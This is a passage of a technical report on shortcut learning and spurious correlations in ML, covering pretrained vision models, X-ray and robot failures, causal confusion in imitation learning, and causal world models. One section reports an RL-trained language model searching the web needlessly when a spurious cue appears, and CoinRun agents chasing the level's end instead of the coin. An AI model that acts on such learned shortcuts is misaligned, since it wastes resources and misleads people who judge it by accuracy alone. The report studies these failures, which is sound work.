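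Changes in the surroundings also affect newer detectors. *Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* (2026) replaced the backgrounds in the MVTec photographs with random textures, which lowered the performance of popular detectors by 1.7 to 16 percentage points. A successor dataset, MVTec AD 2, contains photographs of each scene under at least four kinds of lighting. According to *SuperAD* (2025), one detector's score for locating defects fell by 51.1% under mixed lighting.

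How much a detector's performance drops depends on how the lighting changes and which task is measured. In *Reproducing INP-Former* (2026), overexposure barely affected two versions of a recent detector. Under another lighting change, one version lost 1.7 points at identifying defective products and 9.3 points at locating the defect, while the other lost 5.1 and 4.3 points.

### Learning by matching images

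Pretrained image models often learn by a matching task. SimCLR, a well-known example of such contrastive learning, makes two altered copies of each photograph by cropping it at random, changing its colours and blurring it. A network converts each copy into a list of numbers z, called its representation. For a copy i whose partner is j, the loss is

−ln [exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ/τ)]

where s is the similarity between two representations, τ is a constant and k runs over all the other copies in the batch. The loss is small when a copy is much more similar to its partner than to copies of other photographs. After training, engineers use z as the input to other components.

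The network can lower this loss by representing any feature that both copies share and most other photographs lack. In a picture of an angler holding a fish, the person often fills the centre and so appears in most crops. The person may be enough to match the two copies, in which case representing the fish as well would do little to lower the loss further.

CLIP, another pretrained model, learns to match images from the internet with their captions. Words printed in an image often help identify its caption, so representing text helps CLIP with this task. Kauffmann and colleagues count CLIP as unsupervised because it needs no task-specific labels, although captions carry some of the information that labels would.

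### Text on X-rays, logos on trucks

Kauffmann and colleagues tested a medical classifier built on such a model. They used PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP trained further on captioned radiology images, and fitted a linear classifier to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The data imitated the early pandemic, when few positive cases were available. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) supplied 2,597 images, all negative. A public GitHub collection supplied 342 positive and 193 negative images from many places.

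The classifier's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on positive and negative cases, was 88.6%. It classified every NIH test image correctly. On the GitHub images, its balanced accuracy was 75.2%, and it wrongly reported COVID-19 in 10 of the 25 negative cases (40%), a percentage that is imprecise because the sample is small.

To find the cause, Kauffmann and colleagues used BiLRP, an attribution method that calculates how much each pair of regions, one from each image, contributes to the similarity of two images. Pairs of COVID-positive X-rays were similar largely because of text printed on them. The NIH images had consistent markings in the upper right corner, which the classifier used as evidence against COVID-19. Negative images from GitHub had different markings, so the classifier often misclassified those images as positive.

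This experiment does not isolate the effect of learning without labels. Every NIH image was negative, so telling the sources apart also improved the final classifier's accuracy on its labelled data, as in the example of the two hospitals with differently coloured tissue images. A second experiment allows a better comparison because it includes a network trained with labels. Kauffmann and colleagues fitted classifiers for eight kinds of truck and sixteen kinds of fish to the representations from four networks. One of these networks, Barlow Twins, learns by matching altered copies of photographs, as SimCLR does.

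Some photographs of garbage trucks had a logo in the corner, which was a misleading cue. As a test, the researchers added a similar logo to every truck image. In the fish photographs, the cue was a person, who appears more often with some species than others. The researchers tested separately on images with people, reweighted so that a person's presence no longer helped to predict the species. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

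| Network | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo on all | Fish, original | Fish with people | Fish without people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 | 82.5 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 | 78.4 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 | 81.1 |
| Trained with labels | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 | 81.9 |

When the logo was on every truck, CLIP classified the image as a garbage truck in 55.1% of its errors, compared with less than 15% for the other networks. For images of fish with people, more than 70% of the errors of SimCLR and Barlow Twins fell into the six species that most often appear with people, compared with 55.4% for the network trained with labels.

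Kauffmann and colleagues describe the labelled network as generally more stable, and the attribution maps support this because it was the only network that clearly relied on the fish. Its advantage in accuracy is less consistent, since it lost 4.3 points on fish without people, more than any of the other three. The comparison also favours it because it was trained on ImageNet's labels, which include the same species and truck types. A network trained on labels for an unrelated task might have done no better than SimCLR.

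The paper's broader claim is that these faults come less from the data than from the learning method. The anomaly detectors are good evidence for this, since changing only the exponent in the distance changed how far performance fell. The evidence from the image models is weaker. CLIP relied on logos and SimCLR did not, but CLIP was trained on captioned internet images, so the two models differed in data as well as method.

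Kauffmann and colleagues repaired CLIP by removing the internal features that responded most strongly to text. Removing ten of them from an early layer gave 85.0% on trucks both with and without the added logo. Removing twenty lowered both figures to 81.2%. They report no such repair for the X-ray or fish classifiers.

### One flaw in many components

A component built on a pretrained model often computes only w·z + b, a weighted sum of the model's representation z plus a constant, and its engineers choose just the weights w and the constant b. If z is nearly the same for two species of fish whenever an angler holds them, no choice of weights will reliably separate them. If text strongly affects z, even a small weight makes the output depend on text, so a weak correlation in the component's own training data can create a shortcut.

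Every component that uses z has the same problem. BIFOLD's *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, a summary from the Berlin institute where several of the researchers work, traces PubMedCLIP's reliance on text back to CLIP and calls such shared models a "single point of failure". A car's obstacle detector and novelty detector might both use one pretrained model. If snow made a pedestrian's representation resemble that of an empty road, the obstacle detector could miss the pedestrian and the novelty detector could report nothing unusual.

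Engineers can correct the individual components or the shared model. Refitting the last layer, as Kirichenko and colleagues did with the bird classifiers, works only if the earlier layers still represent the intended features. Kauffmann and colleagues favour correcting the shared model, because otherwise every new component would need the same repair. But they note that retraining is expensive and new versions appear only at intervals, so a known flaw can remain in use.

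### Novelty that the detector cannot represent

A detector that uses pixel distance is sensitive to every difference, including noise, whereas one that uses learned features can miss some differences. As the National Academies explain, a network learns only the features its training requires. A classifier trained with labels needs features that separate its classes, and a model trained without labels needs features that capture how its training data vary. If a new kind of object differs from the familiar ones in a property that never varied in training, the network may not represent that property.

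Suppose the objects in a warehouse's training images differ in width and height but are all opaque. A network can describe them fully with z = (width, height). A sheet of clear plastic 1.2 metres wide and 1 metre high then gets the same z as a loaded pallet of that size. Its distance from the nearest familiar object is zero, so the novelty detector raises no alarm, however low its threshold.

The usual response is to train on the most diverse data possible. The National Academies point out that this gives no guarantee, because nobody can show that the data contain every kind of variation that might matter later.

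### Why unlabelled data cannot separate the factors

If a model could separate the factors behind its images, such as the size of an obstacle and the brightness of the lighting, engineers could discard the irrelevant ones. Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved in 2019 that unlabelled data alone cannot guarantee this separation.

A simple case shows the idea. Let a be an obstacle's size and b the brightness, each rescaled to a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and independent of one another. Now define

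p = (a + b)/√2 and q = (a − b)/√2

The new quantities are also independent and have the same normal distribution. Since a and b can be calculated from p and q, a model that uses p and q can produce the same images with the same frequencies. No amount of unlabelled data can distinguish between the two descriptions. But a braking function that treated p as the obstacle's size would behave differently when the lighting changed.

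The theorem extends this to any two or more independent factors with a probability density. For such factors, infinitely many alternative descriptions mix all the factors together and leave the distribution of the data unchanged. The theorem assumes that the learner has only separate, unlabelled observations and that nothing restricts how the factors produce them. The missing information can come from labels, the order of video frames, pairs of images in which only one factor changed, or justified assumptions about how images arise.

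Unlabelled features can still be useful despite the theorem. Since a = (p + q)/√2, a component that learns from labelled obstacle sizes can recover the size from p and q. But it needs examples in which size and brightness vary separately, or it may again learn a mixture of them.

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models with the leading methods of the time. The random seed and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. The researchers found no reliable way to select a good model without labels.

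### Pretrained vision in vehicles and robots

Despite these faults, pretrained models have made driving systems less sensitive to weather and lighting in recent tests. In *The Constant Eye*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to redraw 2,304 real driving scenes in ten styles, including heavy snow and dusk, while keeping the road layout almost unchanged. They tested each of three driving planners with its original image network, trained on labelled driving data, and again with DINOv3 in its place.

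On styles that were not in any planner's training data, the original versions lost 5.8% to 10.1% of their driving score, while the versions with DINOv3 lost 0.7% to 1.0%. Adding other redrawn styles to the original planners' training data helped less, and they still lost 3.1% to 5.3%.

All the DINOv3 versions kept the pretrained network frozen while the rest of the planner learned. In a separate test with a smaller DINOv3, Wang and colleagues also trained the pretrained network on the driving data. The planner's score on ordinary scenes rose slightly, from 86.4 to 86.8, but the drop in its score in unfamiliar styles grew from 2.2% to 7.5%. The network had probably come to rely more on how the training scenes looked.

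In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, Mallak and Maalouf (2026) found a similar benefit in simulated driving. They trained controllers on rural roads on dry summer days, then tested them with changes to the season, weather, time of day and other conditions. Average success in unfamiliar conditions was 57% for a controller without pretrained features, 84% with features from DINO (a predecessor of DINOv3), and 88.5% with features from BLIP-2, which learns from images and text. The BLIP-2 controller took more than two seconds per decision, far too slow to steer a car.

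A controller can still learn a shortcut when the network beneath it is frozen. Mallak, Aasi and colleagues (2026), in *See Less, Drive Better*, suspected that driving controllers overfit to features that repeat the same information across the image. They hid random image patches from the controller, and performance in unfamiliar conditions improved by 6.2% on average. That fits their explanation, although hiding inputs at random can also help for other reasons.

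Robot arms have shown much larger failures. Sharma, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Action-Image Pre-training for Visuomotor Control*, tested a frozen network called MVP, which had learned by filling in hidden parts of images. Its average success on three tasks fell from 52% to 6% when they added a lamp, and to 10% when they added two extra objects. Their own network, which had also learned from the hand movements in human videos, did better, but its success still fell from 81% to 51% with the lamp. Each task had only 12 trials, but the drop for MVP is too large to be chance.

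Part of the problem is how the controller uses the features. Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *When Pre-trained Visual Representations Fall Short*, froze 14 pretrained networks and trained controllers for simulated robots on their features. The robots performed worse under new tabletop textures and lighting. Adding a layer that learned which parts of the image to use made most of them more robust to these changes, and up to tripled success on some tasks. Average success in the familiar scene rose only from 63.1% to 66.4%. The pretrained networks therefore contained useful information that the original controllers did not use.

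The choice of pretrained model also affects whether a robot learns a shortcut. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained robot controllers on two tasks, each filmed from a different viewpoint, then swapped the viewpoints. Some controllers followed their instructions, which were in the style of spoken language, while others did the task that matched the camera angle.

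The robot data were the same in each case, and a model's results on general vision-and-language benchmarks did not predict which controllers would rely on the shortcut. These models had learned from text as well as images, so the experiment is more about pretrained models in general than about learning without labels.

Good results in one application may not carry over to another. In *HIVE-Bench* (2026), a two-armed robot succeeded in 50% of trials with DINOv2, 41% with its successor DINOv3, which did so well in the driving tests, and 17% with CLIP.

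### Whether labels make a model safer

Models trained with labels did better in the fish and truck tests, but a model trained without them did better in the driving tests. The amount and variety of training data may explain much of the difference. DINOv3 learned from 1.7 billion images, whereas the original planners' networks depended far more on driving recordings with a narrow range of appearances. The fish labels also marked exactly the distinction that the test required.

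Training with labels still rewards a model for using a misleading cue that accompanies the right answer, as with the forklift's floor marking. Wang and colleagues' test with the smaller DINOv3 is the most direct evidence here, because the same network became less robust once it could adapt to the driving task. A rule allowing only supervised learning, which the FIA preferred for vehicles, would therefore not prevent spurious correlations.

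The case for labels is stronger in testing than in training. Kauffmann and colleagues could measure the rise in missed defects only because someone had marked which products were defective. Factory staff who ran the same detector without checking any accepted products would notice only fewer alarms, and might conclude that production had improved.

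## Controllers trained by imitation or by trial and error

Engineers can also train a model to choose a control system's commands, not just to supply information. In imitation learning, the model learns from recordings of a person or another controller doing the task. In reinforcement learning, it learns from rewards. Either way, its commands affect what the sensors measure next, so its own behaviour can create misleading cues.

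### Copying recorded actions

The simplest kind of imitation learning, behavioural cloning, is supervised learning with actions as labels. Each example pairs a state (the sensor readings at one moment) with the action the expert took.

A held-out test on such recordings is informative only if the controller meets similar states in operation, and the controller's own errors can change which states it meets. A car that steers slightly too far left, for example, gets its next image from slightly further left. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes how such deviations can take a controller into states the expert rarely or never visited, where it performs worse.

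If a controller makes a mistake with probability ε at each step in familiar states, and gets every step wrong after its first mistake, the expected number of mistakes over T steps is about εT²/2, compared with εT for a controller that always recovers. With ε = 0.001 and ten commands a second, ten seconds of driving (T = 100) produce about 5 mistakes instead of 0.1.

Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Andrew Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger in 2011. Engineers run the partly trained controller, ask the expert what the right action would have been in the states it reached, add the answers to the training data and retrain. The worst-case number of mistakes then grows in proportion to the number of time steps, T, instead of T².

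### A brake light as a reason to brake

Some cues make these deviations much more likely. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives an example in which two identical networks learn to drive from the same recordings. One receives an image of the windscreen and dashboard, and the other the same image with the dashboard masked. A dashboard light comes on as soon as the driver brakes. Both networks predict the driver's actions well, but on the road only the second brakes for pedestrians. The first brakes in response to the light, which comes on only after the brakes are applied.

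This is causal confusion, in which an imitating controller relies on something that accompanies the expert's action instead of what caused it. In the paper's causal graph, some parts of the current state, such as the pedestrian, cause the driver's current action, while others, such as the light, do not. The previous state and action influence both kinds. A pedestrian who made the driver brake a moment ago is usually still there, and the earlier braking has switched on the light, so the light and the current braking occur together.

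This link no longer holds once the controller chooses the actions. De Haan and colleagues therefore want the controller to learn P(action | do(state)), the expert's response when someone sets the state from outside. If an engineer switched the light on and off at random, the driver's braking would not change.

A rough calculation shows how strong such a cue can be. Suppose a driver brakes once, for 3 seconds, in every 30 seconds of recordings sampled ten times a second. The brake is on in 30 of every 300 samples. Suppose also that an obstacle cue from the camera agrees with the driver's action 97% of the time, whether or not the driver is braking. Copying the previous action is right in 298 of the 300 samples, or about 99% of the time, because it fails only when the driver presses or releases the pedal.

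Suppose the brake is off and the camera reports an obstacle. In the recordings, 1 in 270 moments with the brake off was followed by braking at the next moment, so the odds of braking are 1 to 269 before taking the camera's report into account. If the camera's errors are unrelated to the previous action, its report multiplies these odds by 97/3, or about 32. This gives odds of 0.12, or a probability of 11%.

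A controller that fits these recordings as well as possible, and brakes when the probability exceeds one half, will therefore never start to brake. Its held-out accuracy is above 99%. A controller that uses only the camera does brake for obstacles, but scores 97%.

### Better predictions, worse driving

De Haan and colleagues tested the effect on five simulated tasks: MountainCar (a weak car has to climb a hill), Hopper (a one-legged robot), and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In one version of each task, the controller also received the previous action, as an extra number or as a symbol on the screen. The other version replaced the number with random noise or left the symbol off the screen. The networks and demonstrations were otherwise the same.

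All the controllers predicted held-out actions almost perfectly. Controllers that did not receive the previous action as an input approached the expert's performance as the number of demonstrations grew, while those that did needed many more demonstrations or never caught up. In Pong, adding the previous action reduced the error on held-out recordings but also reduced the score in play.

The paper also reproduces results that Dequan Wang and four colleagues published in 2019 for driving in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. They trained controllers that shared the same architecture, some with a history of the car's past positions and some without.

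| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out data (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The controller with history predicted the expert's actions better than the one without it, but drove about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions. The collision figures vary so widely that their ranges overlap. The table cannot show what information the controller used from the history, although copying past actions would explain the pattern.

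Removing the brake light from the image may not be enough, because other inputs can also reveal what the driver just did. In the inertia problem, which Felipe Codevilla and colleagues described in 2019, a controller that receives the car's speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped. This is nearly always true from one moment to the next in recordings of a car waiting at a red light, but the controller may fail to set off when the light turns green. In the copycat problem, which Wen and colleagues described in 2020, a controller that receives a series of past observations learns to repeat its previous action.

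Leaving out earlier images and actions also causes problems. A single image does not show how fast a pedestrian is walking, and a controller may need to know its previous action to avoid jerky commands.

### Finding the causes by intervening

De Haan and colleagues' repair keeps all the inputs at first and then uses experiments to find out which ones the controller should use. With n inputs, each of which either causes the expert's action or does not, there are 2ⁿ possible combinations. For an obstacle cue, a brake light and a speed reading, there are eight. The method has four steps:

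1. Train one network on all the combinations by hiding a random set of inputs for each example and telling the network which ones are hidden.
2. Choose a combination, let the network control the task with only those inputs, and record the total reward.
3. Estimate from the runs so far how much each input adds to or subtracts from the reward, and choose promising combinations more often.
4. After enough runs, keep the combination with the highest estimate.

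If runs that use the brake light tend to end in collisions, the method gives the light a negative estimate and excludes it. A second version uses an expert instead of rewards. It finds the states in which the different combinations lead to the most different actions, obtains the expert's action for those states, and favours the combinations that match.

On MountainCar and Hopper, the reward version identified the true causes and, after tens of runs, performed almost as well as it would have without the misleading input. The expert version also helped on these two tasks. It needed far fewer questions than DAgger, which took hundreds on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to reach similar rewards. On the Atari games, the reward version improved performance greatly, but the expert version did not help.

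The method needs each input to represent a separate factor. For the games, de Haan and colleagues first trained a model without labels to compress each screen into 30 or 50 numbers. This compression alone lowered performance somewhat. When they deliberately mixed MountainCar's inputs, the reward fell from −137 to −145 with the first version and from −140 to −165 with the second. Locatello's theorem implies that unlabelled images alone cannot guarantee this separation of factors.

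The reward version is also hard to use on real roads. Controllers that rely on the brake light have to drive before the method can detect that the light is misleading, so engineers would need a closed track or an accurate simulator.

### Confusion about causes, or feedback

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, accept that these failures occur but reject the causal explanation. A confounder is a problem when it is missing from the data, and Spencer and colleagues found none missing in de Haan and colleagues' experiments, where the previous state and action were observed. If the data contain every relevant variable, P(action | do(state)) equals P(action | state). Behavioural cloning would then recover the expert's behaviour, given unlimited recordings that cover every state and a model flexible enough to represent the expert.

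Spencer and colleagues attribute the controller's errors to limited data or a model that is too simple. When the controller's input includes a cue such as its previous action, these errors occur mostly at the rare moments when the action should change. Feedback then repeats the errors. For example, a car that brakes by mistake receives "braking" as its previous action and keeps braking. They regard this as ordinary distribution shift caused by the controller's own actions.

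They distinguish three levels of difficulty:

- Easy: the model can represent the expert's behaviour exactly, so collecting more recordings is enough.
- Hard: the model cannot do so, and the controller reaches states that the expert never visited. Someone then has to supply the right actions for those states, as in DAgger.
- Goldilocks: the model is imperfect, but the expert visited every state at least occasionally, so the recordings contain examples of how to recover.

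One proposal for the Goldilocks case is to run the controller in a simulator, measure how often it reaches each state, and give more weight to recordings of states that are common for the controller but rare for the expert. If skids make up 1 in 1,000 of the expert's moments but 1 in 50 of the controller's, each recorded skid counts 20 times. With accurate weights, the bound on mistakes grows in proportion to T, and the expert does not have to supply new commands. This matters because people find it hard to give correct commands at driving speed when the vehicle does not respond to them.

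Spencer and colleagues also found that plain behavioural cloning did well on common benchmarks. With 25 demonstrations, it matched the expert's score of 500 on CartPole, a pole-balancing task, and scored 3,258 on Hopper, against the expert's 3,554. They repeated experiments in which cloning had done badly, including de Haan and colleagues', and got reasonable results with better optimisation and different models. But they concluded that the benchmarks were too easy to show the errors that occur in real vehicles, so these results are weak evidence about driving.

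Training on more recordings of the same kind would help show whether the fault comes from limited data or a hidden common cause. If the data are too limited, the controller should improve as it gets more examples of the driver starting to brake, whereas a fault due to a hidden common cause should remain however many recordings engineers add. In the original experiments, some controllers with the extra input caught up when given enough demonstrations and others did not, so the results are ambiguous.

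More recordings would not change the 11% in the braking calculation. The driver sees obstacles that the camera misses, and the same obstacle causes both the previous and the current braking. Such an obstacle is a hidden confounder, which Spencer and colleagues agree would cause failures even with unlimited data. If the camera never missed an obstacle, the best model would ignore the previous action, and a model could use that action as a shortcut only if the data were limited or the model were too simple.

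An intervention gives a more direct test. Engineers can set the recorded inputs to chosen values in a driving simulator and compare the driver's responses with those recorded for the same inputs. A difference means that the recordings omit something that influenced the driver. Switching the brake light on and off in the controller's input is easier and shows whether the controller relies on it, but doesn't distinguish the two explanations, because the controller might rely on the light under either one.

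*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) distinguishes hidden causes that the expert can observe from those the expert cannot. The expert may see something that the recordings omit, such as an obstacle the camera missed. Past states can help a controller infer what the expert saw, but past actions stop carrying this information once the controller chooses them itself.

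The other kind is noise that the expert does not see either, such as a gust of wind that affects both the vehicle's motion and the recorded action. The recorded action is then the expert's intended action plus the noise u. After a history h, the average recorded action is the average intended action plus E[u | h], the average noise after that history. Because a gust lasts for a while, the history contains information about it, and E[u | h] is usually not zero. A cloned controller therefore learns to reproduce the effect of the wind as if the expert had intended it. More data make the controller's estimate of the average recorded action more precise but do not remove this error.

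Shao and colleagues' solution relies on the noise lasting no more than k steps. They look for a controller whose errors average to zero for every history that ended k steps ago, because such a history contains no information about the current noise. The method outperformed earlier ones in simulated tasks. But engineers have to know roughly how long the noise lasts, and the longer it lasts, the less information the old history contains about the current state.

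### Misleading cues in current robots

A misleading cue can also come from the scene rather than from past actions. In an experiment in Agia's Stanford dissertation, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a robot arm had to pull a book from a shelf. The right movement was vertical if another book lay on top and horizontal otherwise. The demonstrations contained equal numbers of both movements, but each movement occurred more often with one background colour.

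The tests used the white background, which had mostly appeared with horizontal pulling. The robot succeeded in 11 of the 25 trials (44%). It often pulled horizontally even though there was a book on top, and the book fell.

The dissertation's repair method, CUPID, looks for the demonstrations responsible for such failures. It runs the controller 25 times, records which runs succeed, and estimates how much each demonstration influenced the controller's actions in each run. Demonstrations that mainly encouraged the actions in failed runs are candidates for removal. In this case, these were the demonstrations of horizontal pulling against a white background. After CUPID rebalanced the data, the success rate rose to 84%.

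CUPID needed test runs in which the misleading cue affected the robot's behavior, but unlike most methods for correcting image classifiers, it did not need anyone to label the cue. A competing method trained a classifier to distinguish the states in failed runs from those in successful ones. It appeared to attribute the failures to the stacked book, which was present in them, instead of the background. Like the robot, it appeared to rely on a feature that was only correlated with the outcome.

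Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, found causal confusion in a different setting. They wanted to improve a large pretrained robot controller, the base model, without retraining it. A human operator takes over when the robot is about to fail, and a small module learns corrections from these takeovers. The robot carries out the base model's action plus the correction. The module keeps learning while the robot works, so it also has the approval problems of a self-updating model.

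Giving the module the base model's action seems natural, since the module has to correct that action. If the base model commands a movement of 5 millimetres and the operator makes one of 2, the module's correct output is 2 − 5 = −3. A module that receives the 5 can produce the −5 by changing its sign, but it still has to learn the operator's 2 from the camera images. When the system adds the correction to the base model's action, the 5 cancels out.

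Guo and colleagues prove that this holds in general. Let b be the base model's action, h the operator's action and Δ the module's output. The module's error is

Δ − (h − b) = (b + Δ) − h

The right-hand side is the error of a controller that copies the operator directly and outputs b + Δ. If the module receives b as input, each module corresponds to exactly one such controller, and the two make the same errors. Finding the best correction is therefore the same problem as learning the whole action from the takeovers.

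With unlimited takeovers this would do little harm, because an accurate copy of the operator is a good controller. But here a small module has to learn a complete skill from a few hours of corrections, in the situations where the much larger base model failed. Spencer and colleagues' emphasis on limited data and simple models fits this case well, even though Guo and colleagues call it causal confusion.

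The solution was to give the module the images, the robot's state and the length of the planned movement, but not the base model's action. The base model computes its action from much the same information, so a large enough module could in principle reconstruct the action and cancel it again. The solution probably works because the module is too small to do this.

In a simulated task of placing a soft pad on a target, the base model succeeded in 57.5% of trials. Adding the correction module (the full method) raised the success rate to 95.0%, but adding a version of the module that also received the base model's action lowered it to 40.0%. In many of that version's failures, the gripper moved back and forth above the target until time ran out. The pad still covered more of the target on average with that version (50.9%) than with the base model alone (39.3%), though less than with the full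 method (80.4%).

Guo and colleagues also tested a real robot that inserted three kinds of plug into sockets, with ten trials per kind. Two hours of human corrections raised the average success rate from 10.0% to 53.3%. Retraining the base model with two hours of corrections gave 20.0%, and a reinforcement learning method with the same amount of human work reached 3.3%. The improvement is large for 30 trials, but the robot still failed almost half the time.

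### Whether acting teaches causes

A program that learns by trial and error chooses actions and observes the results. These interventions remove one source of spurious correlations. The survey *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (da Costa Cunha, Liu et al., 2025) describes the bias that arises when a hidden confounder influences both the recorded actions and the reward.

A learner that tries actions at random avoids this problem, but one that works only from old records does not. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, gives the example of airline data in which holidays raise both ticket prices and sales, so higher prices appear to increase sales.

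A learner that chooses its own actions still does not control everything it observes. A forklift that learns by trial and error can find out what happens when it stops or drives on, but it does not decide where the pallets and floor markings are. In the earlier warehouse example, the obstacle-like shape was a correct cue in 90% of images and the floor marking in 95%. Suppose the forklift loses 100 points for a collision and 1 point for a needless stop. It should then drive on only if the probability of an obstacle is below 1 in 101, or about 1%.

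The policy with the highest reward is to stop if either cue is present and drive on if both are absent, since the probability of an obstacle in this warehouse is then about 0.6%. In the second warehouse, where markings are unrelated to obstacles, that probability is 10%. The forklift still drives on, and collides about 17 times as often where both cues are absent. Learning from rewards produced the same dependence on the marking as learning from labels.

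The learner's own behaviour can also create misleading correlations. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues cite work on "policy confounding", which can arise when a learner explores too narrowly. For example, if the forklift settles on one route early in training, a lamp that it always passes just before a junction can become its signal to turn. The lamp may be useless when the forklift approaches from another direction.

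In an early demonstration, published in 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents to play CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the player collects a coin. The coin was always at the far right of the training levels. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level. During training, agents had earned the reward whether they were pursuing the coin or the end of the level, so the rewards could not distinguish between the two goals.

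Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, found a similar effect in a language model that could search the web or run Python code. They trained it by reinforcement learning on 500 factual questions and 500 mathematical ones. In one experiment, every factual question began with a line that looked like a reference to a web index. The line did not indicate whether a search was necessary.

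They then added the line to school-level mathematics problems, where searching does not help. The model searched in 40.1% of cases with the line and 0.9% without it. Its accuracy was 83.0% with the line and 84.4% without, so a test that measured only accuracy would hardly have revealed the shortcut. The reward had also depended only on the final answer, so an unnecessary search usually did not lower it.

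The shortcut did not appear in every condition. Adding cues that suggested programming to the mathematical questions rarely led the model to use Python unnecessarily. During training, the model had improved on factual questions but hardly at all on mathematics. Yang and colleagues suggest that a cue becomes linked to a tool only once the model has learned to use that tool well. If they are right, a controller could become more prone to shortcuts as it becomes more capable.

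They also varied how reliably another cue accompanied the factual questions. The cue clearly increased unnecessary searches at 80% or more, but the effect largely disappeared at 70% or less. This threshold is uncertain because they trained only one fairly small model and ran each condition once.

Changing the reward removed the shortcut. A second language model judged whether each use of a tool was necessary, and each unnecessary use reduced the reward by half a point. The cue then changed the search rate by at most 0.3 percentage points, and overall accuracy did not fall. The equivalent for a vehicle would be a penalty for braking without a reason, which requires some way to judge during training whether there was a reason.

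### What robustness requires

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a theorem that might seem to conflict with these shortcuts. An agent that decides well under a sufficiently large set of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. An agent here is anything that chooses an action to achieve a goal. The changes are interventions that set a variable or alter its value regardless of the other variables, and random mixtures of such interventions. The theorem assumes that the agent knows which change has occurred, which makes its task easier.

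The wiper example shows why robustness requires causal information. Normally, wipers are on because it is raining, so a car should brake earlier. If a technician is switching the wipers on and off at random, the car should ignore them. If someone has sprayed water on the road on a sunny day, the car should brake early even though the wipers are off. A controller that responds correctly in all three cases must encode that rain affects both the wipers and the road, and that the wipers do not affect the road.

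The proof recovers this information from the agent's decisions. Suppose a collision and a needless stop are equally bad, so the agent should stop when the probability of an obstacle exceeds one half. An experimenter tells the agent that, with probability q, someone has placed an obstacle ahead, and that nothing else has been changed. If the usual probability of an obstacle is p, the probability is now q + (1 − q)p. If the agent switches from driving on to stopping when q reaches 0.375, then p must be 0.2, because 0.375 + 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.5.

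The whole causal graph and its probabilities, for every variable that affects the outcome, can be recovered by asking similar questions about the other variables. This fails only in environments whose probabilities happen to balance exactly. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than the best possible, the recovered model has a small error that grows in proportion to the shortfall. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to make good decisions under these changes.

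The theorem is compatible with the evidence of shortcuts because it assumes an agent that is already robust. It does not show that training with rewards produces such an agent, and Richens and Everitt note that no agent can learn a causal model that its training data do not determine. The CoinRun agents and the tool-using model failed when someone changed a single feature, so the theorem does not apply to them. For engineers, the theorem means that a controller without the relevant causal information will fail under some change of conditions, however well it performs in testing.

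The proof does not yet cover control loops, because it assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the environment variables that determine the outcome. This holds when a program classifies an image, but not when a car brakes and so changes its distance from the obstacle. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper, *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*. "Mediation" here means that the decision affects the outcome through the environment.

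Engineers can make some of the necessary interventions during training if they have a simulator. If they place floor markings at random in a virtual warehouse, the markings no longer predict obstacles, and a forklift that learns there gains no reward from following them. This works only for features the engineers thought to vary. A feature that always accompanies obstacles in the simulator, such as a shadow the graphics software draws the same way every time, can still become a shortcut.

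## Why data from a working control loop hides causes

A simulator is useful for training only if it responds to commands as the real process does. Engineers often fit such a simulator, or the model a controller uses to plan ahead, to logs from a plant or vehicle in service. But a controller was already correcting disturbances when those logs were recorded, and its corrections can make a command look useless or even harmful.

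A thermostat turns the heating up on a cold night and down on a mild one. If it works well, the room stays at 20 °C. The log then contains large changes in heating and almost none in temperature, so a program that looks for a link between them finds nothing, although the heating keeps the temperature steady. With cruise control, engine power likewise rises and falls with the hills while the speed hardly changes.

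*When causation does not imply correlation* (Kennaway, 2015) reports a simulation of a controller of this kind. The controller's output directly affected the controlled variable, yet the correlation between the two was 0.002. The correlation between the output and the disturbance was −0.999, although the controller measured only the controlled variable. Collecting more data does not help, because good control keeps the first correlation near zero. Many methods for inferring causes from data assume that a cause and its effect are correlated, so they fail on data from such controllers.

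### What a regression learns from a thermostat

Let y be the room's deviation from its target temperature and u the heating above or below its usual level. The disturbance v is the deviation that weather and open windows would cause if the heating stayed at its usual level. Suppose that

y = b·u + v and u = r − K·y

Here b is the effect of one unit of heating in degrees, and K determines how strongly the thermostat reacts. The test signal r is a random extra amount of heating, unrelated to v, and is zero in normal operation. The equations ignore the time that heat takes to arrive. Solving them gives

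y = (b·r + v)/(1 + bK) and u = (r − K·v)/(1 + bK)

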